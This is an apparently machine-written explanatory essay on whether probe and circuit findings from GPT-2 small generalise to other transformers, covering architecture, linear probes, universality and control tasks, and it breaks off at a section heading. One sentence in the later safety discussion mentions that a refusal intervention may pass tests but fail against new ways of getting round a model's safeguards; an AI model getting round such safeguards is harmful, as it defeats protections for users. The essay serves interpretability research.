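# Whether probing a single pre-trained GPT-2 model generalises to claims about transformers in general

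## What is a probe of GPT-2, and what is being generalised?

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. GPT-2 is a transformer, a neural network made of stacked layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Most language models share this design. To study the inside of such a network, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural.

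Many claims about how transformers work internally are based on experiments with GPT-2 alone, often with a single downloaded copy of its smallest version. Extending such a result to other transformers means inferring from a sample of one. Whether the inference holds depends on what the probe measured and which other models the claim is meant to cover.

### How a decoder-only transformer works

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer. It processes text from left to right, and the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the computation in the form used below. The sizes given are for GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models.

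The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 items. Each vocabulary item has its own row of 768 numbers in a large table, the embedding matrix E. A second table, P, holds a row of 768 numbers for each position in the text. The vector at position i starts out as the sum of the two:

xᵢ = E(token at i) + P(i)

This vector is the beginning of the residual stream at that position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus 24 updates. The numbers computed this way for a particular text are the model's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

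An attention block contains 12 attention heads that work side by side, and these heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. For position i it computes a score for every position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / √64

Both xᵢQ and xⱼK are vectors of 64 numbers, and their dot product is large when they point in similar directions. A softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights a(i, j) that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted sum Σⱼ a(i, j) xⱼVO to the residual stream at i. In the sentence "The painters near the old bridge were tired", a head could carry information from "painters" forward to "bridge", where the model has to predict the verb.

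The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector x by a matrix A to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function g to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B to get back to 768 numbers, so its output is g(xA)B. A LayerNorm step comes before each of the two blocks. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift.

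After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix U to get one score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary items, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts all the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. No labels mark which nouns are plural, so if the activations carry that information, it is because it helps with prediction or is a by-product of something else that does.

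### GPT-2's design and data

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. These dimensions are the same as those of OpenAI's earlier GPT model, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018). The three larger versions of GPT-2 are deeper and wider.

| Model | Parameters in the 2019 paper | Corrected count | Layers | Width of residual stream | Release of weights |
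|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 768 | February 2019 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | May 2019 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | August 2019 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | November 2019 |

The two columns of counts differ because the original figures were wrong, as OpenAI later noted beside its code. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gives a third figure for GPT-2 small, 85 million parameters, which is the 124 million without the tables E and P.

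GPT-2 was trained on WebText, a collection that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gathered web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The team included no links from after December 2017 and removed all Wikipedia pages because some test collections draw on Wikipedia.

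Several features of GPT-2's design matter for comparisons with other transformers. GPT-2 learns its position table P during training, whereas the original transformer computed its position vectors from sine and cosine functions. The table has 1,024 rows, so the model cannot handle a text longer than 1,024 tokens. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm at the input of each block and once more after the final layer, whereas the first transformers applied it at the output of each block. GPT-2's matrix U is E with its rows and columns swapped. This shared matrix holds nearly a third of the small model's parameters (about 38.6 million of 124 million), and the sharing may influence the geometry of the representations between E and U. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero at each training step.

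### What a linear probe is

Let h be the activation vector at one chosen layer and position. In GPT-2 small, h has 768 entries. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is a vector of 768 weights, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the property is present. The probe's verdict is "yes" when w · h + b is above zero. In geometrical terms, the probe divides the 768-dimensional space of activations with a flat boundary, and w is the direction at right angles to it. For a property with more than two values, such as part of speech, the probe has one weight vector for each value and a softmax in place of the formula above.

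To train a probe, a researcher collects sentences with known labels (y = 1 if the property is present, y = 0 if it is absent), runs them through the language model, and stores h for each. The language model's own weights do not change. The researcher sets some of the sentences aside and, on the rest, adjusts w and b to make the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible. This quantity is large when the probe gives high probability to the wrong label. The result that appears in a publication is usually the accuracy on the sentences set aside, which played no part in the fitting.

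High probe accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the labels. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, it does not show that the language model uses the information for its predictions. The probe may also have learned the task by itself, which researchers check using control tasks with random labels.

Published results often have the same form as this invented example. A researcher writes 10,000 English sentences like the one about the painters, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, and runs them through GPT-2 small. The researcher records the residual stream after layer 6 at the last token before the verb in each sentence, then trains a linear probe on 8,000 of these vectors to tell singular from plural. The probe classifies 1,900 of the remaining 2,000 sentences correctly, an accuracy of 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

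The researcher has found a fact about one layer of one set of weights, tested on one kind of sentence. The researcher could report only that, or could claim more broadly that GPT-2 encodes the grammatical number of the subject, that language models do, or that transformers represent grammatical number by the middle of the network. The evidence for each claim would be the same 2,000 test sentences.

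### Five ranges for one claim

The versions differ in range, that is, in the set of models they cover. Five ranges are worth keeping apart, from the narrowest to the widest:

- This checkpoint: the one set of trained weights for GPT-2 small that OpenAI published.
- This training recipe: every network with the same design, data and settings as GPT-2 small, whatever random numbers its training started from.
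- GPT-2 at all sizes: the four models in the table above.
- Decoder-only language models: the GPT-2 family together with others that predict text from left to right, such as GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia and Llama.
- All transformers: decoder-only models, encoders such as Google's BERT, encoder-decoder models such as T5, and transformers for images or sound.

Outsiders cannot test the recipe-wide claim exactly, because OpenAI never released WebText or disclosed the exact details of training, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* download page. The nearest substitutes are replications, such as a set from Stanford University, listed by Nanda, that has versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium trained from five random starting points.

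When the claim covers more models, its content has to change too. Layer 6 is halfway up GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, but an eighth of the way up GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Anyone who extends the invented result to the whole family must decide whether it concerns the sixth layer or the middle of the network, and the experiment on GPT-2 small cannot distinguish between the two.

Decoder-only models differ from one another in design. GPT-Neo, a replication of GPT-2 by the research group EleutherAI, has separate input and output matrices, was trained without dropout, and limits attention to the previous 256 tokens in every other layer. GPT-J, from the same group, encodes position by rotating the vectors inside each attention head and runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel. Any of these differences could affect a given finding, and it is hard to predict which will. Nanda gives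 an example from a circuit in GPT-2 small, a group of attention heads that together pick the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. When researchers switched off a head that supplies the name, other heads that had contributed little until then took over its function. Nanda guesses that these backup heads are an adaptation to dropout during GPT-2's training. If so, we could infer little from them about models trained without dropout. But Nanda has also heard that they appear to some extent in GPT-Neo, which counts against the guess.

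The same probe result can mean something different in another transformer. In "The painters near the old bridge were tired", GPT-2's activation at "bridge" cannot contain information from "were", because the verb comes later. BERT processes a sentence in both directions at once, so its activation at "bridge" may contain information from the verb, which shows that the subject is plural. The same 95% accuracy would therefore be weaker evidence that BERT had kept track of the subject. The claim doesn't apply literally to a transformer that classifies photographs, because a photograph has no grammatical subject. An author who wants to include such models has to make a more abstract claim, perhaps that transformers come to represent useful properties of their input along straight directions, and one probe for plural subjects is weak evidence for that.

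Some authors take this step in passing. Ferrando and colleagues confine their primer to decoder-only models but add in a footnote that most of the insights remain relevant for encoders and encoder-decoder models. They may well be right. Much of the older probing research was on BERT, an encoder, so researchers have generalised in both directions. The footnote relies on the universality hypothesis, that different models learn the same features and circuits.

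### Why GPT-2 became the usual specimen

Researchers use GPT-2 mostly because it is convenient. Anyone can download the weights, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence, and the small model runs on an ordinary computer. In mid-2026, when GPT-2 small was seven years old, Hugging Face showed about 10.1 million downloads of it in a single month. TransformerLens, a free library that Nanda developed, loads GPT-2 and lets a researcher record or replace any activation. GPT-2 has also had no further training on human preferences, which suits people who want to study the effect of next-word prediction by itself.

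Earlier results on a model lead researchers to study it again. Other researchers have used the circuit for names in GPT-2 small to check their methods and as a starting point for asking whether similar circuits exist elsewhere, and both uses require going back to the same model.

Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022), in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, are unusually open about why they chose GPT-2. They write that it is neither the most recent nor the best open model, but that it balances complexity and efficiency well and doesn't need expensive hardware. In a footnote they add that, because GPT-2 is popular, studying it may be more useful, at least in the short term, than studying a larger system that few people can run.

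These are good reasons to study GPT-2, but none of them suggests that it is typical. Nanda reports a related complaint that the discoverers of the circuit for names chose their task because it was easy to interpret, and considers the complaint fairly legitimate. It applies at least as well to the choice of model.

### A broad title and a narrow one

In September 2022 Dar, Geva and colleagues, in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, proposed a way to interpret a transformer's weights without running any text through it. Their method is not a probe, since it needs neither labels nor activations, but it raises the same question of range. The idea is to multiply a weight vector by the embedding matrix, here in the orientation U with one column per vocabulary item. The product is a score for every item, and the items with the highest scores serve as a description of what the weight vector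 does. The algebra behind it is short. If U′ is a matrix for which UU′ = I, the identity matrix, then any weight matrix A that acts on the residual stream satisfies

A = A(UU′) = (AU)U′

so one can move from the residual stream to the vocabulary and back without loss.

This argument applies to any transformer with the usual kind of embedding matrix, although it leaves out LayerNorm and the constant terms, which Dar and colleagues call a standard simplification. The practical version is less general. An exact U′ produced poor word lists, so they used the transpose of U instead. They conjecture that this works because language models are trained using the same matrix to take tokens in and to predict them. Many models later than GPT-2 no longer share the matrix in this way.

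Most of the experiments were on GPT-2 medium. The team picked a few of its 384 attention heads by hand and printed the pairs of vocabulary items that each connects most strongly. Some heads linked words by gender, others by geography, spelling or part of speech. For the feed-forward blocks, they showed random examples from the roughly 5% of input and output vector pairs whose top 100 items overlapped by at least 15%. Outside GPT-2, they used the vocabulary to match layers between two BERT models with different random starting points, and layers with the same number tended to match. They also tried to pass the internal states of one model to another, without training, to classify film reviews. In about 30% of attempts, the combination reached 70% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

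In their abstract, Dar and colleagues refer to "a trained Transformer" and "ample evidence" but do not mention GPT-2, even in the version published at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2023. They are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they acknowledge that most of the work focused on GPT-2, partly because of shortcomings in the framework at the time, and say they expect the difficulties with other language models to be resolvable. The algebra and the BERT result give their broad wording some support. But the algebra guarantees only that the word lists exist. Whether the lists make sense to a human reader is an empirical question, and the evidence that they do is mostly a selection of examples from one size of one model family.

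Huynh and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 shows implicit causality, the tendency of speakers to connect a verb with one of its two participants as the cause. After "John scared Mary because", for example, most people continue with something about John. The team combined 246 verbs with 14 pairs of nouns, such as "man" and "woman", in both orders to make 6,888 sentence openings, then compared the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to "he" and "she" after each one. GPT-2's preferences generally followed the human ones, but they were at chance for sentences with a female subject and a verb that suggests the subject is the cause. In a second study, native speakers judged whether 1,000 of GPT-2's continuations were reasonable, and only 32% received an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The team concluded that GPT-2's choice of pronoun probably rests on superficial regularities.

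This test examined only behaviour, not activations, and the same procedure would work on any language model. The researchers ran it only on GPT-2, so they decline to make claims about the cognitive capacity of language models in general and write that their findings "cannot be generalised to other language models or other languages".

Even here the scope is a little unclear. The findings are meant to describe "the English GPT-2", a name that covers four models, but the paper links to the download page for GPT-2 small. In its discussion, the paper suggests more broadly that the higher-level reasoning that explanations require "may not be present in language models like GPT-2".

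## What kinds of general claim can one model support?

Huynh and colleagues suggest that higher-level reasoning may be missing from "language models like GPT-2", which is a claim about what is typical of a group of models. Other researchers claim that at least one transformer can do something, or that all transformers do it. A result from a single model can settle some of these claims but is only weak evidence for others.

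### Existence, universal and typicality claims

An existence claim holds that at least one model has some property, so one example proves it. In the invented experiment, a linear probe of layer 6 in GPT-2 small distinguished singular from plural subjects with 95% accuracy. If the experiment was sound, a linear probe can read a subject's number from the activations of a transformer trained only to predict the next token. No later finding about Llama or BERT could overturn this. It would be good evidence against the view that a network cannot learn grammatical number without labelled examples.

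The proof covers only what the probe measured, a correlation between activations and labels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such evidence does not show what a layer computes. The claim "Some transformer computes the subject's number in its first six layers" is also only an existence claim, but the probe's 95% accuracy does not prove it.

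A result from one model can refute a claim about all models but cannot prove it. Bereska and Gavves (2024) give an example in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space, and its strictest form covers every feature. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and interventions confirmed that the models use these circles to calculate with days and months. Bereska and Gavves call the result an existence proof for non-linear representations, which makes it a counterexample to the strict hypothesis. It does not refute the looser claim that most features are directions.

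A probe can fail because of how its labels were chosen, even when the model represents the information. Li and colleagues studied a GPT model trained on the board game Othello and could decode the board from its activations only with a non-linear probe, which looked like another counterexample. Nanda and colleagues then labelled the pieces as the player's own and the opponent's, instead of black and white, and a linear probe was enough. If the probe for plural subjects had stayed at 50% in GPT-2 small, that would have refuted the claim that this kind of probe, with these labels, works a given distance into every transformer, but left open whether every transformer keeps track of grammatical number.

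A typicality claim is about what most models do, or how often they do it, so it needs a sample of models. Finding a property in one model is compatible with almost any proportion of models having it. If only three in ten language models encoded the subject's grammatical number at mid-depth, a model picked at random would still have a 30% chance of doing so, and GPT-2 was not picked at random. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 270 models trained on the same task, classifying strings of parentheses. The models clustered around different rules for generalising to new strings. Someone who studied only one of them could have described its rule perfectly without learning that there were others.

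Many published sentences leave it unclear which of these claims the author is making. "Transformers represent grammatical number by the middle of the network" could mean that some, most or all transformers do. If challenged, an author who studied only one model can say they meant the existence claim, but most readers will have read the sentence as being about transformers in general.

### What population does GPT-2 come from?

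Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) treats generalising from one model as a sampling problem. He starts from an old distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Someone who maps a circuit in GPT-2 small only to understand that model is doing idiographic work and doesn't need to generalise. If the aim is to learn how language models work, the same study is nomothetic, and GPT-2 small is a sample of one from a larger population.

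Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. But no one has established which instances make up the population. It could be every released language model, every model a laboratory might train with current methods, or every setting of the weights that the transformer design allows. "Most models" means something different in each case. For example, nearly all possible settings of the weights produce gibberish, so hardly any finding about a trained model would hold for most of them.

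The available models are also a biased sample. Companies and research groups build them for their own purposes, so, as Trott points out, they do not represent the full range of possible models. Cognitive science has similarly relied too heavily on experiments with English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, although psychologists could at least name the population they wanted to study, which was human beings.

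Trott acknowledges that the question is hard to study, since the developers of most models have released neither repeated training runs nor checkpoints from partway through training, but he doesn't think this makes it less important. He recommends starting with unusually open model families such as OLMo 2 and Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI built for research. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows this approach. To check whether a pattern in one copy of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, recurred elsewhere, the researchers repeated experiments on other training runs of that model and the full analysis on the much larger Pythia-410M.

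### What two models can have in common

Before checking whether a finding holds in another model, a researcher has to decide what would count as the same finding. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives an invented example. A researcher studying Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each, finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 connect nouns with their modifiers, such as "fox" with "quick" and "brown". There is no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job in another model, even one with the same design and training data.

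The formula for an attention block shows why. With h as the number of the head, the block adds the following to the residual stream at position i:

Σₕ Σⱼ aₕ(i, j) xⱼVₕOₕ

Each attention layer adds its heads' outputs together, so swapping heads 1 and 2, along with all their matrices, does not change the model's output. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 12 heads can be ordered in about 479 million equivalent ways. A head's number is only a label, because which head ends up with a particular function depends on the random starting weights.

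The layer number is more informative because layer 5 receives what layer 4 has written, and swapping two layers would usually change the output. A claim about relative depth can therefore carry over to other models. For example, researchers could look in a model of any size for a head at about mid-depth that connects nouns with their modifiers.

The weights of a linear probe have the same problem as the head numbers. One can shuffle the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream consistently throughout the network without affecting its output, so the probe's list of 768 weights means nothing in another model. The existence of a suitable direction is a better candidate for generalisation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Roeder and colleagues that bears on this. Models that learn to predict through a linear output layer have representations that are determined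 only up to an invertible linear map. Suppose that a second model's activation for every sentence is h′ = Mh, where M is an invertible matrix. If the first model has a probe with weights w, then the weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw give

w′ · h′ = w · h

for every sentence. The second model then has a linear probe with exactly the same verdicts, even though its weights are different. The theorem is about models that make identical predictions and about the vector that enters the output layer, so it guarantees nothing about layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

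Trott proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model may correspond to one in another. He takes the idea from neuroscience, where every brain is different but researchers still identify cell types by their function, activity over time, connections or gene expression. The claims in the table apply his axes to an invented attention head that carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

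| Axis | What corresponds | Example of a general claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Every model tested has a head that carries the subject's number to the verb. |
| Positional | Where it is | The head is about halfway through the layers. |
| Developmental | When it forms during training | The head appears after the model has read about 2 billion tokens. |
| Relational | How it connects with other components | The head is in the layer after a head that connects nouns with their modifiers. |
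| Configurational | Its geometry | The head's weights lie in the same region of the space of possible weights. |

A claim can generalise in some respects but not others. In Trott's experiment with Pythia, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times in different training runs, but not always in the same layer.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, but that the others are still informative. If two circuits do the same job but form at different times, researchers can look for the difference in design that explains it. We can be more confident that two circuits are the same if they match in timing, position and connections as well as function.

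Trott's best example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that whatever token came next then will come next again. These heads match across models in function, timing during training, relative position and their connection to a head that attends to the previous token. Trott knows of no test on the configurational axis.

### Strong and weak universality

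Many generalisations from one model rely on the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar features and circuits form in different models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented evidence for it from image classifiers, none of which was a transformer. Neurons that detect curves appeared in four networks of different design, as did neurons that detect a boundary between coarse and fine detail. Olah and colleagues called the hypothesis speculative and their evidence anecdotal, because they had not yet compared many features or circuits.

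Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of universality in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models follow common principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Bereska and Gavves draw the same distinction and attribute the variation to random starting points, training settings and architecture.

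Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on small networks that they could analyse completely. In the main task, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, a and b, and has to identify the single rearrangement c that has the same effect as combining them. The networks learned to replace each rearrangement with a matrix ρ and to score every possible answer c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

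where tr is the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest for the correct answer. The team also trained ordinary feed-forward networks and transformers on this and six similar tasks, with four random starting points each, and all of them used this method.

However, several different sets of matrices work for each task, and networks used different ones in different training runs. In 50 runs of the main task, networks most often used two sets, typically the same two. Some used others or more than two, and one set of six-by-six matrices never appeared. These results support weak universality and count against strong universality. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand others.

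A researcher with only one of those 50 networks would have found a method that other networks share and a choice of matrices that many of them do not. The researcher could not have told from that network alone which part was general. Even a correct analysis of one network can be too specific. Nanda and colleagues had earlier worked out how a network adds numbers modulo 113, and they described its method in terms of sines and cosines. Chughtai and colleagues recognised these as the entries of the matrices for that task, and they saw the general method only because they compared several tasks.

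Whether universality holds also depends on how abstractly one describes the models. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same modular addition data had learned completely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares the overall shape of the representations in such networks and finds them equivalent, so the 2023 result may not be a counterexample to universality. But at a high enough level of abstraction, any two networks that solve the same task look alike, and no experiment could refute weak universality.

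The evidence from large language models is mixed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, reports that some circuits are universal but many are specific to a model or a task. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, all of which can compare numbers. The models gave similar answers but computed them differently. Models in the Qwen family consistently relied on a few attention heads to write the relevant information. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

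### Why models might converge

One reason to expect universality is that most language models learn to predict the next token from similar text about the same world. Bereska and Gavves add that the world may contain natural abstractions, concepts that any learning system would tend to arrive at.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, arguing that networks of many kinds are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They offer three reasons. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, and predicting varied text amounts to many tasks. Second, if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it, while two small models may learn different approximations. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

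Huh and colleagues tested the idea across text and images by giving captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each item, they found the nearest neighbours in both models' representations and calculated the share that the two had in common. This share was higher for better language models, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. The team leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

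Part of the apparent convergence between models comes from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and that this excess grows with the models' width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched. After they corrected for the effects, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models' representations still agreed significantly on which items are close neighbours, but not on how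 far apart they are.

Shared neighbours are some evidence that a probe result generalises, but they aren't enough. Two models might both place sentences with plural subjects near one another, while a flat boundary separates these sentences from the rest in only one of the models.

The argument that larger models converge also counts against generalising from GPT-2 small. Among the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, the more capable ones had similar representations and the weaker ones varied more. If language models follow the same pattern, GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is a poor representative of transformers, and a larger model would be a better one to study.

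### Is it enough to understand one model?

One defence of single-model research is that nobody needs to generalise, because automated tools can repeat the analysis on each new model. Trott replies that a theory of which models share which mechanisms would still be valuable as a measure of how well researchers understand them, and that if tools analysed large numbers of models, researchers would need concepts to describe how the results agree and differ. Needing to repeat the analysis also implies that the first result does not establish what the next model does, which is the main point in dispute.

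Researchers may be able to reuse an analysis of one model on another instead of repeating it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred probes and other tools between 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews averaged 89.5% accuracy when built in the target model itself. Transferred probes averaged 81.7% when the map was fitted to ordinary questions, 89.6% when the prompts also included reviews, and 57.5% when they were only mathematics problems. Guessing would give 50%.

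Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference by coverage. Let δ be the direction that the probe uses in the first model, and let S be a matrix that shrinks any direction in which the mapping prompts vary little. Their coverage score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

where the double bars stand for length. It is close to 1 if the prompts cover the probe's direction and close to 0 if they miss it. They prove that, if two models correspond linearly on the prompts, a transferred tool goes wrong only through the part of it that the prompts leave uncovered.

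None of the 11 models was a GPT-2, but the method suggests a way to transfer the probe for plural subjects, though the prompts would have to include sentences like the one about the painters. The experiment is good evidence that many current language models share linear structure. A researcher still has to run the second model to fit the map, and needs labelled sentences to check that the probe works there. The method is an efficient way to test another model, but it does not justify conclusions about models that nobody has examined.

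Another defence is that people may need to understand only one AI system to decide whether that system is safe to use. Trott accepts that research that aims only to understand a particular model can ignore generalisation, but he argues that the field as a whole is looking for universal circuits. He also cites Olah and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features if universality is true in its strongest form, but will have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year" if it is mostly false.

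The safety argument is reasonable, but it supports studying the deployed model, which is rarely GPT-2 small. Even then, some problems of generalisation remain. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention may make a model refuse harmful requests in tests but fail against new ways of getting round its safeguards.

Some researchers defend studying GPT-2 because they expect the first language model to be by far the hardest to understand. Nobody knows how to write a program that speaks fluent English without machine learning, so fully explaining any model that does would be a breakthrough, and the next model should be easier. This is a good reason to start with a small model, but it is mainly a reason to expect better methods and more experience, which could help with other models even if none of the findings about GPT-2 applied to them.

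A finding about GPT-2 has a better chance of generalising if the mechanism is closely tied to next-token prediction. Trott's leading example is induction heads. They work on sequences of tokens, the units that a language model processes, and researchers did not define them in advance by an abstract human concept. Detecting repeated sequences also clearly helps with prediction, so training on the same objective favours learning it in any model. Trott also looks for mechanisms that could help to explain more complex behaviour. Induction heads may qualify because some seem to match kinds of token as well as exact repetitions, which could help a model learn from examples in its prompt. Researchers disagree about how much they contribute to this learning.

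By this standard, the subject's number is a fairly good candidate for a general claim. It is a concept from human grammar, but a model that lacks the information will often wrongly predict whether "was" or "were" comes next. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a weaker candidate, because they may be a by-product of dropout. Even for the subject's number, the link to prediction gives a reason to expect that other models carry the information in some form, but much less reason to expect it at layer 6 or along a single direction.

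## What does a successful probe show about GPT-2 itself?

A researcher has to establish what the plural-subject result means in GPT-2 small before extending it to other models. The probe classified 95% of the test sentences correctly, but it may have learned the task from the labelled examples while relying little on what GPT-2 had computed. The layer 6 activations may encode whether the subject is singular or plural in a form that is no easier to read than the text itself. Or the information may be easy to read there, but GPT-2 may not use it to choose between "was" and "were".

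Researchers developed the main checks for these problems between 2019 and 2021, mostly on BERT and on ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. Their results therefore don't measure GPT-2, but the problems come from the logic of probing, so they arise for GPT-2 as well.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

GPT-2's activation at "bridge" in "The painters near the old bridge" may contain enough information to identify the earlier noun, "painters". The probe could then memorise whether each noun in its training sentences is singular or plural, and score well even if GPT-2 had no common representation of plural subjects.

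Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. Such labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its label. The gap between the two tasks is the probe's selectivity:

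selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose the 10,000 sentences use 200 nouns as subjects, each in the singular and the plural. The researcher flips a coin for each of the 400 forms and labels each sentence with its subject's result. The same kind of probe, trained on the same 8,000 activations with the new labels, classifies 70% of the 2,000 test sentences correctly, so its selectivity is 95 − 70 = 25 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer might reach 96% on the real labels and 92% on the coin flips, a selectivity of 4 points. Its extra point of accuracy on the real labels would be little evidence about GPT-2.

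Even a linear probe, with 768 weights, can memorise any labelling of 400 linearly independent vectors. If layer 6 held one fixed vector for each noun form, the probe could therefore learn the coin-flip labels as easily as the real ones. A simple precaution is to test the probe on nouns that never occur in its training sentences.

Hewitt and Liang's experiments used ELMo and the task of assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech. All figures are percentages, except selectivity, which is in percentage points.

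| Activations | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| First layer | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| First layer | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The larger probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one but much better at memorising. It also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, which matters for anyone studying grammatical number. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper name separately and combined them itself.

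The last row of the table shows a different check, which Zhang and Bowman had used in 2018. The recurrent layer has random weights and receives ELMo's trained word vectors as input. It has learned nothing about context, yet a probe on its output scores within a percentage point of a probe on the trained first layer. Most of the 97.2% therefore reflects the word vectors, since the word alone usually determines its part of speech.

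For GPT-2 small, the researcher would replace all the weights with random ones, run the same sentences and train a new probe. Attention scores in an untrained transformer are close to zero, so each head averages the earlier positions about equally, and some trace of "painters" reaches "bridge" without any training. If the new probe gets 80%, only the remaining 15 points are evidence of something GPT-2 learned.

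Selectivity cannot replace this comparison, because the untrained layer in the table has a selectivity of 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, which is too generous unless the researcher has also tried random weights. Low selectivity is ambiguous too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. After all, a probe can look up a word's label only if the activation identifies the word.

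Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes outscored their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. If sentences with plural subjects happened to be longer, researchers could test a GPT-2 probe the same way, by shuffling labels among sentences of equal length.

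### How easy is the information to extract?

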